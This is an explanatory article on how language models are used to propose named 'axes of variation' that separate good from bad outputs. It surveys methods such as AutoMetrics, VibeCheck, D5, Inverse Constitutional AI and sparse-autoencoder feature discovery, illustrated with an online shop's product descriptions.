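# Axes of variation between good and bad model outputs, and their use as evaluation criteria

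## What an axis of variation is

An axis of variation is a named dimension on which a language model's outputs differ, with a description of what it means for an output to be low or high on it. One example is tone, which runs from formal to friendly. Such axes are of interest because ordinary user feedback, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers, ranks outputs without explaining the ranking. Anyone who wants to score new outputs automatically or change what the model produces needs that explanation. Since at least 2022, researchers have asked language models to supply it by reading two groups of texts, such as high-rated and low-rated outputs, and naming ways they differ.

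Suppose an online shop uses a language model to write its product descriptions, and someone on the team has given about 80 of them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without comments. The team wants to know what separates the good descriptions from the bad, mostly because the model will write thousands more that nobody has time to grade. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a method for turning sparse feedback into scores. One of their datasets was a real collection of 100 product descriptions graded good or bad. The example here uses 80 because, on three larger datasets, the agreement between their scores and human ratings stopped improving at about 80 labels.

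### A name and two poles

An axis has a name, a low pole and a high pole. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system for comparing two language models, gives the example "Tone: low = formal, high = friendly". It also requires that people can perceive the difference, which rules out many differences that a statistical test might find. A judge compares two outputs for the same prompt and returns 1 if the first is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are level or the axis does not apply (for example, coding style when neither output contains code). An axis therefore orders outputs without specifying which pole is better.

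For the shop, imagine two descriptions of the same flask. One reads "A premium flask that everyone will love". The other reads "Keeps tea hot through a night shift and fits a bicycle bottle cage". An axis on which they differ could be:

*Concreteness of use. Low: praises the product in general terms. High: describes particular situations in which a buyer would use it.*

The poles of an axis need to be written out because its name alone is too ambiguous. The opposite of friendly might be formal, hostile, or just brief, and a judge given only the word "friendliness" has to choose among these itself.

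Showing a language model good and bad outputs and asking how they differ closely resembles the repertory grid, an interview technique that the American clinical psychologist George Kelly devised around 1955. The interviewee considers people they know three at a time and names a way in which two of them are alike and the third is different. For example, "My father and my boss are tense, my wife is relaxed" yields the contrast tense versus relaxed. A careful interviewer then asks for a more behavioural description of the two ends, and the interviewee rates everyone on a five- or seven-point scale between them. The comparisons continue until no new contrasts appear. Both ends of a contrast are needed to define it, since "good" as opposed to "poor" is a different idea from "good" as opposed to "evil". The important difference between the two procedures is that Kelly's interviewees explained their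 own distinctions, while the axes a language model names are a hypothesis about the distinctions behind the team's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### The same difference in other forms

Researchers record differences between outputs in several forms, which they don't carefully distinguish. Here is the flask example in each form.

| Form | The difference, written in that form | What scoring returns |
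|---|---|---|
| Axis | Concreteness of use. Low: general praise. High: particular situations of use. | A position, or an order between two outputs |
| Predicate | "Mentions a concrete use" | True or false |
| Comparative predicate | "Is more concrete about use" | True or false of a pair |
| Principle | "Select the description that ties the product to a concrete use" | A winner |
| Rubric item, yes or no | "The description names at least one situation in which a buyer would use the product" | Credit or no credit |
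| Rubric item, by level | 1: general praise only. 3: one use, in passing. 5: several features, each tied to a situation. | A score from 1 to 5 |
| Unnamed feature | One number inside a trained network that tends to be larger when a description names a use | A number with no words attached |

A predicate is true or false of a single text. It is easy to check but doesn't capture degree, so a passing mention of picnics and three well-chosen situations both count as true. A comparative version captures some of the degree. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) defines a hypothesis as a phrase *s* paired with a function of two texts. The function equals 1 when people consider the first text "more *s*" than the second, as decided by majority vote among crowdworkers. This orders texts much as an axis does, but only one pole is described in words. *Goal Driven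 Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) presents a later system that also returns predicates, and takes as input two bodies of text and a statement of what the user hopes to learn from them.

A principle, such as "Select the more polite output", is an instruction for choosing. It already contains a preference, and applying it to a pair of outputs picks a winner without showing how much the two differ. Rubrics come from education. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. It separates analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions independently, from atomic ones, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. An axis fits naturally into an analytic rubric and a predicate into an atomic one, once somebody has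 decided which answer earns credit.

The unnamed feature differs from the others. Ryan and colleagues include something close to it as a baseline. They fine-tuned a small language model, ModernBERT-large, to predict the human grade directly from the text, so its output is a number for each description. If the model has learned to detect concrete uses, nobody can tell that from the number, so nobody can object to it or tell the copywriting model what to change.

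### When an axis becomes a criterion

The axis "formal to friendly" describes how outputs vary. It becomes a criterion, a statement of one thing on which a judge scores an output, when somebody chooses a preferred direction, as in "friendlier is better." This step looks small, and it is easy to take without noticing.

Dunlap and colleagues separate the axis from the question of which end is better. Their judges decide only which output lies higher on each axis. A separate regression, fitted to people's choices between the outputs, then shows which end people tended to prefer. Ryan and colleagues give the proposer, the language model that names candidate axes, one set of examples labeled "good" and another labeled "bad", and the wording of the resulting axes usually indicates which end is good. For the product descriptions, one axis was "Avoidance of Weaknesses". According to its description,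 good examples omit product drawbacks, while bad ones mention flaws such as "may clog pores" or use hedging language.

Rewritten as a plain axis, that becomes *Mention of drawbacks. Low: none. High: names flaws or hedges its claims.* Someone then has to decide which end is better. The original wording built in a preference based on a few dozen thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but a shop with a high rate of returns might well choose the other end.

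How much the distinction matters depends on the axis. It is clearest for length, because a program can count words without interpreting the text, and the count doesn't show whether longer or shorter is better. After fitting its measures to human grades, *AutoMetrics* discards any model-written measure that counts against an output, because the model wrote those measures so that higher scores would mean better outputs. It doesn't apply this rule to ready-made measures such as length, since a longer text can be worse.

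Length also shows that "direction" is a simplification. A product description can be too short or too long, so the preferred region is somewhere in the middle. The number of customer reviews quoted is a similar axis in the product data. The five-level rubric that the model wrote gives its top score to descriptions with one or two specific, authentic quotations, and its bottom score to those with no reviews or with five or more.

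Which end of the friendliness axis is better depends on the task. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that one might pick the friendlier Llama model for customer service and the more formal Claude for coding. Formal and friendly are also not strict opposites, since a letter can be both formal and warm. An axis from formal to friendly combines two differences, formal versus casual and cold versus warm, that occur together in the outputs of some models. A criterion that favors one end of the axis therefore rewards both differences.

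Description and preference are hard to separate for accuracy, because "low accuracy" is already a complaint. Accuracy could be defined neutrally as the share of claims in a product description that match the manufacturer's details, but almost nobody would prefer a low share. A judge needs those details to score accuracy, whereas it can score friendliness from the description alone. Accuracy also doesn't cover omissions, since a description that leaves out the clogged pores can still be accurate in every sentence.

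### Labels, judges and agreement

A label marks an example as good or bad. In the datasets that Ryan and colleagues used, the label was a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for product descriptions, a rating from 1 to 5 for travel plans, and, for code, whether the programmer accepted the suggested edit. A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, with one marked as better. Because the prompt is the same, the topic cannot explain the choice. Topic can still affect the labels on the product descriptions. If most of the disliked descriptions happen to be for face creams, "talks about skin" will separate them from the liked ones without measuring quality.

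A judge is a language model that scores outputs, either against a criterion or for overall quality. The simplest judge in the *AutoMetrics* comparison was asked only whether each product description was good or bad. A reward model also scores outputs, but developers train it on labels, typically thousands of them, to return one number for quality. Chen and colleagues object that such numbers collapse several judgements into a coarse signal, much like the complaint about thumbs ratings.

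Held-out data are labelled examples that the proposer never sees and that are not used in any fitting. They matter more when there are few labels. Ryan and colleagues had 57 product descriptions to learn from. If a model proposes a dozen or more axes for so few examples, one of them may correlate with the grades by chance, and that correlation should disappear on held-out examples.

To measure how well scores agree with human labels, many of these studies use Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose the team ranks four descriptions P, Q, R, S from best to worst, and a judge ranks them P, R, Q, S. Four items make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five of these and disagree on one, Q against R. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

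τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Unrelated ones give about 0.

Thumbs complicate this because two descriptions with the same thumb are tied. Suppose P and Q have a thumbs-up, R and S have a thumbs-down, and the judge gives all four different scores, with P and Q on top. The judge has made no mistake, but only four of the six pairs can count as agreements. The usual correction for ties, a variant called tau-b, gives 0.82 here. For 80 descriptions split evenly between up and down, a judge with no tied scores can reach at most about 0.71. A judge that answers only "good" or "bad" isn't subject to this limit, since its ties can fall in the same places as the team's.

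So a modest tau on thumbs data can be better than it looks. On the product descriptions, with the open model Qwen3-32B as judge, Ryan and colleagues report a tau of 0.38 for their combination of measures and 0.27 for the judge with the single question, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The fine-tuned predictor, which has no named axes, scored 0.05. That is perhaps unsurprising with so few training examples, and it doesn't show how an unnamed feature would do with thousands of labels.

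### Three questions about a proposed axis

Suppose a language model has read the team's two piles and proposed the axis "Concreteness of use". The team first has to test whether liked descriptions score higher on this axis than disliked ones in examples the model hasn't seen. The test is necessary because a fluent model will usually propose a plausible difference between any two piles of text, even if the texts were split at random.

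An axis should also be scorable, meaning that two judges who read the same pair of descriptions should place the same one higher on it. Dunlap and colleagues drop an axis when their two judges agree too weakly. An axis may fail this test even if its name sounds clear, as "engaging" probably would.

An axis can distinguish outputs without measuring the quality the team wants. Dunlap and colleagues give the example of frequent use of the letter "e", which could distinguish two models but would be unlikely to predict anybody's preference. The harder cases are axes that do predict the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings stand in for a target quality, which is whatever the team needs from a description. They may not reflect it, because the grader was in a hurry or because grading changed the grader's standards (researchers call this criteria drift). For example, leaving out that a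 cream may clog pores could be a real difference between the two piles and easy for a judge to score, but the shop would not want to reward it.

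## How a model proposes axes from good and bad examples

The shop can't test an axis such as "Concreteness of use" until someone has named it. Some methods for finding axes show a model two sets of texts, while others show it pairs of outputs for the same request. The methods also differ in how many texts they put in one prompt and whether they reveal which texts people liked. Each of these choices affects which axes the model proposes.

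### Five texts from each group

The pattern goes back to *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, which used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as its proposer. The prompt contained five texts from each of two groups, followed by the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". GPT-3's completion, such as "is more positive", became a candidate. The prompt included only five texts per group because GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

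A typical continuation was "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, and the second describes a whole group, so nobody can check it on a single text. The researchers therefore blocked words such as "group" and cut each continuation off at the first comma or full stop.

Two groups usually overlap, so five texts chosen at random may include some that don't show the difference at all. To find clearer cases, the researchers trained a smaller model, RoBERTa-Large, to predict which group a text came from, and sampled from the texts it classified most confidently. They drew ten random sets from the top 5% of texts, ten from the top 20% and ten from the full collection, then generated two completions per set, for a total of 60 candidates. Choosing the clearest texts makes a difference easier to name, but it probably also favors whatever difference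 the smaller model learned most easily, which could be a difference in topic.

Since GPT-3 had read only ten texts for each candidate, a second model, the verifier, checked the candidates on more of the data. For a candidate *s*, it took a text *x*₁ from one group and *x*₀ from the other and answered whether *x*₁ was more *s*. It then answered the same question with the texts swapped. Writing V = 1 for "yes" and V = 0 for "no", the score for the pair was:

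½ × (V(*s*, *x*₁, *x*₀) − V(*s*, *x*₀, *x*₁) + 1)

A verifier that outputs "yes" for everything scores ½ on every pair, the same as guessing. The system averaged this score over 400 random pairs and kept the five best candidates.

GPT-3 was not specifically trained to describe differences, so the researchers created training data for this task. They collected 302 hypotheses, such as "loves school" and "is written in first person", and used GPT-3 to write texts that fit them. Crowdworkers checked the texts. The researchers then trained the proposer to recover each hypothesis from five texts that fit it and five that did not.

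The evaluation used 54 existing classification datasets for which people had already described the difference between the two classes. The smaller version of GPT-3, with neither fine-tuning nor the verifier, produced a description close to the human one for 7% of the datasets. Adding the verifier raised this to 31%, and fine-tuning raised it to 61%. The largest GPT-3 reached 76%. The scoring was lenient in that a system got credit if any of its five descriptions was close. GPT-3 is also very old now, so the 7% is weak evidence of what a current model can do with a plain prompt.

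The system also found differences that users of the datasets had overlooked. Several research groups had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can recognize subjective sentences. The system described one class as film reviews and the other as plot summaries, which is how the creators of SUBJ had built it. This is encouraging for the shop because it shows that a proposer can find the real difference between two piles, but it is also a warning because that difference may be that one pile contains most of the face creams.

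### Telling the proposer what to look for

Two sets of text nearly always differ in several ways, most of which don't interest the person asking. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* presented D5, a system that adds a stated goal to the prompt. The proposer was again GPT-3, but in a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its prompt contained the goal, a few random samples from each set, and a request for a list of hypotheses. The system repeated this with different samples until it had 60 hypotheses, then ran the whole process again to find things that were more often true of the second set. Predicates need this second run because each one covers only one direction, while a proposer that writes out both poles of an axis covers both at once.

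The goal describes how the two bodies of text were produced, who is asking, and what they want to understand. Suppose a teacher compares high-scoring essays with low-scoring ones to learn about writing style. "Writes in first person" would be a useful answer. "Achieves higher scores" is true of the first group by definition, so the teacher learns nothing from it. "Argues for abortion" might also be true, but it isn't about style.

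The researchers tested whether a proposer uses the goal by including a second, irrelevant difference in each problem. In SYND5, a set of 300 artificial problems, a language model wrote pairs of text collections that differed in two of three respects: topic, genre and language. For example, one collection might be entirely in English and the other in French, while between 60% and 100% of the texts were about sports in the first collection and art in the second. If the goal was to find differences in topic, "is sports-related" was correct and "is in English" was wrong, even though language was the more obvious difference. Another language model, Claude-v1.3, judged whether each answer matched the intended one.

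With the goal in the prompt, the system was correct 12% more often than the 2022 design, which has no goal. The test favors the version with the goal, since a system without it can only pick the intended difference by luck. Stating the goal also produced relevant candidates 31% more often on OPEND5, a collection of 675 real problems from fields such as business, politics and education. That result is probably closer to the shop's situation, but a relevant candidate can still be false, so D5 uses a separate model to check.

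A small experiment also tested whether a proposer could improve without any human answers. An open model, Flan-T5, suggested several hypotheses for a group of four texts, scored them on those same texts, and trained on the best one. The idea is that checking a difference is easier than thinking of it. The training made the model better at describing differences.

For the shop, a useful goal would be something like "explain what about the writing, rather than the product, separates the liked descriptions from the disliked ones". That one sentence directs the proposer away from axes based on the product, such as whether it is a face cream.

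### A prompt that asks for axes

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan et al., ICLR 2026) uses a prompt that tells the proposer to generate "axes of variation". The prompt has five inputs, shown here with values the shop might use.

| Input | What it contains | The shop's version |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | What the model that wrote the outputs was trying to do | "Write a product description from the manufacturer's details and customer reviews" |
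| Target name (optional) | The rating to explain, which can be as vague as "quality" | "Grade" |
| Good examples | Outputs that rate highly on the target | Descriptions with a thumbs-up |
| Bad examples | Outputs that rate poorly on the target | Descriptions with a thumbs-down |
| Number of axes | How many to return | 5 |

The proposer returns exactly that many axes, in order of importance, each with a name and a one-sentence explanation. According to the instruction, the axes will measure the model's performance and so should be "informative and useful for the model to improve on". This presumably discourages axes the writing model can't control, such as the kind of product it has to describe.

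The target name matters when each output has several ratings. HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot answers that Ryan and colleagues also used, has separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A short, accurate answer would be a good example for correctness but a low-scoring one for verbosity, so the choice of target changes which answers are used as good examples.

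How to choose the examples is much less clear. The paper's appendix says the proposer reads "high-scoring and low-scoring data points", but not how many it reads, what the cut-off is or how they are sampled. It does describe sampling evenly from five rating bands, but for a different component, a judge that learns from graded examples. The cut-off is obvious for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but not for ratings from 1 to 5, where comparing 5s with 1s should bring out gross failures and comparing 5s with 4s finer points.

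Now suppose the shop runs this prompt. It first sets aside 24 of its 80 descriptions as held-out data, which leaves 28 liked and 28 disliked ones. All 56 fit easily into the prompt of a current model. The proposer might return this list:

1. *Concreteness of use.* Good descriptions name situations in which a buyer would use the product, while bad ones praise it in general terms.
2. *Call-to-action strength.* Good descriptions end with a specific, urgent invitation to buy, while bad ones have a vague invitation or none.
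3. *Avoidance of weaknesses.* Good descriptions leave out drawbacks, while bad ones mention flaws or hedge.
4. *Formatting compliance.* Good descriptions use headers and bullet points correctly, while bad ones contain links or formatting errors.
5. *Restraint in sensory language.* Good descriptions focus on function, while bad ones dwell on how the product feels on the skin.

The first and last axes are invented for this example. The other three paraphrase axes that *AutoMetrics* produced for the real product descriptions.

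All five sound equally plausible, but they may have different origins. The proposer probably has to compare the two piles to name the first. The second could come straight from the copywriting model's prompt, which in the real dataset includes an explicit request for a call to action. A proposer that has read that prompt could list this axis without reading any descriptions. The fifth is the face-cream problem again, worded as though it were about style. The proposer's own prompt requires five axes, so it has to produce five even if the piles differ in only three ways.

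The explanations don't show whether the model found an axis by comparing the examples. Those for the product descriptions often contrast "good examples" with "bad examples", which suggests a comparison. For chatbot helpfulness, one axis was "Accuracy and Correctness", explained as the factual correctness and reliability of the information. The raters may well have cared about this, but a model could have written the same explanation without any examples. The order of the list is also only the proposer's guess, and *AutoMetrics* uses the human labels to estimate the importance of each measure separately.

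### Looking for what the first axes missed

*VibeCheck*, by Dunlap and colleagues, uses GPT-4o to propose axes over several rounds. In each round, GPT-4o reads 20 pairs of outputs that two language models, A and B, wrote for the same prompts. It reads them in batches of five and names axes on which the two models differ. Its instructions are to propose specific, mutually exclusive axes and write out both poles. GPT-4o tends to produce five to ten axes at a time, so the system condenses the combined list to the most frequent ones.

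Judges then score the pairs on these axes, and the system drops the axes that fail its tests. A simple classifier uses the scores on the remaining axes to predict which model wrote which output. The current axes don't explain the pairs it gets wrong, so the system gives those pairs to the proposer and asks for axes that aren't already on the list. Dunlap and colleagues normally run three rounds, and they found that new axes no longer reduced the errors by much after three to five rounds.

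The loop looks for differences between models, but the shop wants to know what makes a description good. The shop could adapt the loop to predict which description people prefer and send the wrong predictions back to the proposer. It might discover, for example, that people reject very concrete descriptions when the details are invented. But some of the wrong predictions would come from graders misclicking, and the proposer would try to explain those too.

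Dunlap and colleagues compared the axes with the findings of an earlier study, in which 200 people examined answers by humans and by GPT-3.5. The system found most of the same differences. It did not find that GPT-3.5 may make up facts, or that GPT-3.5 sticks to the literal question while people digress and pick up on hidden meaning. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the proposer missed these weaknesses because GPT models themselves have them. A simpler explanation for missing the invented facts is that they often look just like real ones unless the reader checks them.

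The list was also partly redundant, although the model had been asked for mutually exclusive axes. Three of its ten axes, on longer, more thorough and more comprehensive answers, matched a single human observation about length and detail.

### One pair at a time

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reduced the examples in each prompt to a single pair. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model gives feedback according to a written list of principles, the constitution. The inverse problem starts with people's choices and looks for the principles behind them. Formally, the aim is to find a constitution *c* that maximizes

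agreement(original choices, choices a model makes using *c*)

with at most *n* principles in *c*. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match.

The algorithm has five steps: generate, cluster, subsample, test and filter. Suppose someone preferred the shop's flask description about the night shift and the bicycle bottle cage to the one about "a premium flask". In the generation step, a language model (GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4o in the experiments) is given both descriptions and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it. It might propose "Select the description that ties the product to a concrete use". Because a single pair is consistent with several principles, it might equally propose selecting the longer description, the one that mentions bicycles, or the one without the word "premium".

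The generation step runs separately on every pair, so it produces many principles that state the same idea in different words. The algorithm then converts each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar principles into clusters, and picks one at random from each cluster. Findeis and colleagues warn against using too few clusters, because a good principle may then be grouped with others and never get tested.

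In the testing step, a model judges whether each remaining principle favors the first text in a pair, favors the second, or isn't relevant, and repeats this for every pair. Comparing these votes with the original choices gives a count of correct and incorrect votes for each principle. The filter removes principles that don't help to reproduce the choices and, by default, those relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. If the shop had 40 pairs and only one mentioned a bicycle, the filter would remove the bicycle principle.

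The algorithm ranks the surviving principles by correct votes minus incorrect votes, which favors those that apply often. Suppose "Select the longer description" is right on 24 of the 40 pairs and wrong on 16, for a score of 8. A principle about invented features that is right on all five pairs it applies to scores only 5, although it is much more reliable. A short constitution could therefore include the principle about length and leave out the one about invented features.

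To test whether the method could recover known rules, Findeis and colleagues built a dataset of 30 pairs from three arbitrary rules: prefer cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The resulting constitutions often came close to the original rules. This suggests that the model drew on the examples, since it probably wouldn't propose such arbitrary rules otherwise. Real choices are more complicated because several motives can affect the same pair.

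### Piles or pairs

Pairing good and bad examples for the same product would avoid the shop's face-cream problem. With unpaired piles, the proposer has to infer that the difference in products is irrelevant, perhaps with the help of a stated goal.

But the shop has only one description per product, each rated thumbs up or thumbs down, so to get pairs it would have to generate second descriptions and ask someone to choose between them. Pairs also hide flaws that both outputs share. If both descriptions of a cream are far too long, comparing them shows only why one was slightly better. If each were rated separately, both would probably get a thumbs down, and the proposer could compare them with shorter descriptions of other products.

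Both designs tend to miss rare flaws. Suppose 5% of the disliked descriptions invent a product feature. A random sample of five disliked descriptions has only a 23% chance of including at least one of them and about a 2% chance of including two or more, and one odd description among five doesn't look like a pattern. A prompt with all 28 disliked descriptions would include one or two on average, which are still easy to miss.

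A proposer should be better at finding rare flaws when it reads each pair in a separate prompt, because it can focus on that pair. But if a flaw decides only 5% of the pairs, the default filter in *Inverse Constitutional AI* removes the resulting principle. *VibeCheck* also favors common differences when it condenses its list, although later rounds may recover some that it dropped. A shop worried about rare but serious errors, such as false claims about allergies, would do better to write those criteria by hand than to wait for a proposer to find them.

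### Saying which side is good

*AutoMetrics* and *Inverse Constitutional AI* tell the proposer which outputs people preferred. *VibeCheck* labels the outputs only as model A's or model B's, and uses preferences later. The 2022 system similarly used the labels "group 0" and "group 1". D5 is in between, since its goal may reveal that one set of reviews gave ten stars and the other none.

Telling the proposer which examples people liked helps it prioritize. Two piles of product descriptions may differ in twenty ways, and the labels let the model focus on the differences that plausibly matter to a reader. Stating a goal made D5's results more relevant, which suggests that this sort of information is useful, although a goal isn't the same as a set of labels.

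If a model is told which examples are good, it can fall back on its existing ideas about good writing and propose axes such as clarity, accuracy and engagement. These sound plausible whether or not they separate the two groups. Hiding the labels makes this harder, but the model can still guess which group is good if the other is full of spelling mistakes.

Hiding the labels also helps keep the preference out of an axis's wording. A proposer given the examples only as groups A and B might have written "Mentions drawbacks" instead of "Avoidance of Weaknesses".

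## Axes from learned text features and from written feedback

All the methods so far begin by asking a model how outputs differ, so they can find only the differences that the model detects and reports. Two other approaches ask the model later. One first searches for a measurable property of the texts that predicts the label, then asks a model to name it. The other starts from comments that people wrote about the outputs. At the shop, a comment might be "I still don't know whether this fits in my bag", which gives the team more information than a thumbs-down.

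### What a sparse autoencoder does

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which two of the studies below use, produces 1,536 numbers per text. People can rarely interpret one of these numbers on its own, because each depends on many properties of the text.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that translates an embedding into features that are easier to interpret. Its encoder turns the embedding *e* into *M* feature values, *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from them. Only *K* of the *M* values may differ from zero for any one text. Leaving out constant terms and a step that removes negative values, the calculation is:

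*z* = TopK(W₁*e*)

*ê* = W₂*z*

TopK keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ to minimize the squared distance ‖*e* − *ê*‖² between *e* and the rebuilt embedding *ê*, without using labels.

The limit on active features makes sense because a catalog may cover hundreds of subjects while a single description covers only a few. Under that limit, the network tends to learn features for things that occur separately, such as references to travel or an invitation to buy, though this isn't guaranteed. The network also doesn't name the features, so the shop would know that feature 17 is active in a description but not what the feature means.

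### Selecting features, then naming them

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) present HypotheSAEs, which finds and names predictive features in three steps:

1. *Encode.* Train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of all the texts, and record the value of every feature for every text.
2. *Select.* Fit a regression that predicts the label from the features, with a penalty on the total size of the weights (a technique known as the lasso). The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. The method adjusts it until the desired number of features remains, such as 20.
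3. *Name.* Show GPT-4o ten texts in which a selected feature is strongly active and ten in which it is only weakly active, and ask for a concept that is present in the first ten and absent from the others. Repeat this to get three candidate names, test each on 200 more texts, and keep the one that fits best.

GPT-4o gets no information about which texts people liked. Its task is also easier than that of the proposers in the previous section, because the ten texts that strongly activate a feature should all have something in common.

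The name replaces the feature from then on, so the method works only if the two match. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much the mismatch can cost. They measure how well a feature separates the labels by *S*, the difference between the average label when the feature is active and when it isn't. For labels between 0 and 1:

*S*(name) ≥ *S*(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller of the shares of texts without the concept and without the feature)

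Precision is how often the feature is active when the named concept is present, and recall is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of the shop's descriptions, and people liked 80% of those and 50% of the rest, so *S* is 0.30. If the model names the feature "mentions travel" and precision and recall are both 90%, δ is about 0.11, so the name must separate the labels by at least 0.19. If both are 60%, δ is about 0.44, which is larger than *S*, so the formula no longer guarantees any separation.

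Movva and colleagues compared their method with direct prompting, using HypoGeniC, which asks a model to propose hypotheses from labeled examples and then more from the examples it gets wrong. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The researchers counted how many were statistically significant on held-out data in a regression that included all 20.

| Dataset and label | Significant, HypotheSAEs | Significant, HypoGeniC | Prediction, HypotheSAEs | Prediction, HypoGeniC |
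|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines: which of two got more clicks | 15 | 3 | AUC 0.69 | AUC 0.65 |
| Restaurant reviews: star rating | 15 | 12 | R² 0.76 | R² 0.78 |
| US congressional speeches: party | 15 | 5 | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.68 |

(AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the hypotheses explain.)

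HypotheSAEs found 45 significant hypotheses to HypoGeniC's 20, but it predicted the labels only slightly better, and slightly worse on the reviews. Its main advantage is therefore that it explains the labels in more detail. HypoGeniC's strongest hypotheses about restaurants included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the star rating, while HypotheSAEs found specific complaints about food poisoning and dishonest business practices. Some of its hypotheses overlap too, though, since six of the 15 significant ones about restaurants concern staff or service.

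The comparison was slightly uneven because HypoGeniC used the smaller GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses. Both models are also old now, and a current one can read far more examples at once. The difference in time and cost may last longer. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while HypoGeniC took almost ten hours and cost $11.02, although it used less than a fifth as many speeches.

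The smallest of these three datasets had about 8,800 training examples, and the shop has 56. Since the autoencoder doesn't need labels, the shop could train it on thousands of ungraded descriptions and use the thumbs only to select features. But with hundreds of features and 56 thumbs, some features would match the thumbs by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) adapts the approach to datasets of several hundred texts. It uses an autoencoder already trained by someone else, with around 10,000 features, and a statistical procedure that limits the probability of making more than a chosen number of false discoveries. Such autoencoders often come with feature names, but Carlson warns that these usually fit new data poorly, so his method writes new ones from the texts under study.

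### Features of preference pairs

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to pairs of answers. They subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train the autoencoder on the differences. They use only 32 features, with about four active per pair. The sign of a feature's value shows which answer has more of the property, so each feature works like an unnamed axis. GPT-5 then names each feature after reading five pairs with large values for it.

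*What's In My Human Feedback?* distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference only if the two answers differ in that respect. If every answer is formal, people's choices can't show whether they like formality. A team can check what a dataset can measure from the features alone, before paying for labels. In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 different language models, the pairs differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, the pairs differ more in content, such as whether they discuss the environment.

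Expressed preferences are estimated with a regression that predicts people's choices from a feature, controlling for the difference in length. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In many of these pairs, the refusal was appropriate and the winning answer was unsafe. By contrast, in HH-RLHF, a dataset built to train helpful and harmless assistants, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance by 14 points.

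A proposer that relies on its own ideas about quality is unlikely to suggest "complies with harmful requests" as a reason for preferring an answer. Movva, Milli and colleagues report that *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which proposes principles from one pair at a time, missed this preference on LMArena. Their method also found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*.

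They then corrected the labels by switching the winner and loser in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a benchmark's safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores didn't fall noticeably. The researchers used the feature to find the pairs, but they had to decide for themselves that the refusals were better.

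Some patterns are harder to interpret. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that this was because the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, not because people were hostile to the environment. The pattern's name was accurate, but "avoids mentioning sustainability" would be a bad criterion for a question about solar panels. The method is prone to this problem because it uses embeddings of the answers and not of the prompts. Adding the prompts didn't improve its predictions, but even better predictions on the same dataset wouldn't necessarily prevent the mistake on new prompts.

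Embeddings are also unlikely to show whether an answer is correct, so the researchers removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. For the shop, this means the features would probably not reveal invented product details.

### How well the names fit

To test a feature's name, Movva, Milli and colleagues asked a model which answer in each of 300 held-out pairs fit the name better, then calculated the correlation between the model's choices and the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features had names with a statistically significant correlation, and the researchers discarded the rest. The mean correlation across all features was 0.33.

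This is a low bar. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a name can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the feature. Some of the disagreement between names and features may come from the model that applies the names, and the researchers describe the names as a starting point for looking at the data. A shop that uses a name without reading the descriptions behind it could score something quite different from what predicted the thumbs ratings.

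A stronger check compared the features with the reasons annotators had written for 5,000 of their choices. The method had never used these reasons. A model judged that 60.4% of them matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. So the features capture some of people's stated reasons, although many feature names are evidently broad enough to match by chance.

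The features could also change from one training run to the next. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points often learn different features. Movva, Milli and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF and found that most features in one had a similar counterpart in the other, perhaps because 32 features leave less room for variation than the many thousands in other work. But they matched features by the similarity of their names, and some of the matches they show are loose, such as one between questioning the user's motives and a more general failure to address the request.

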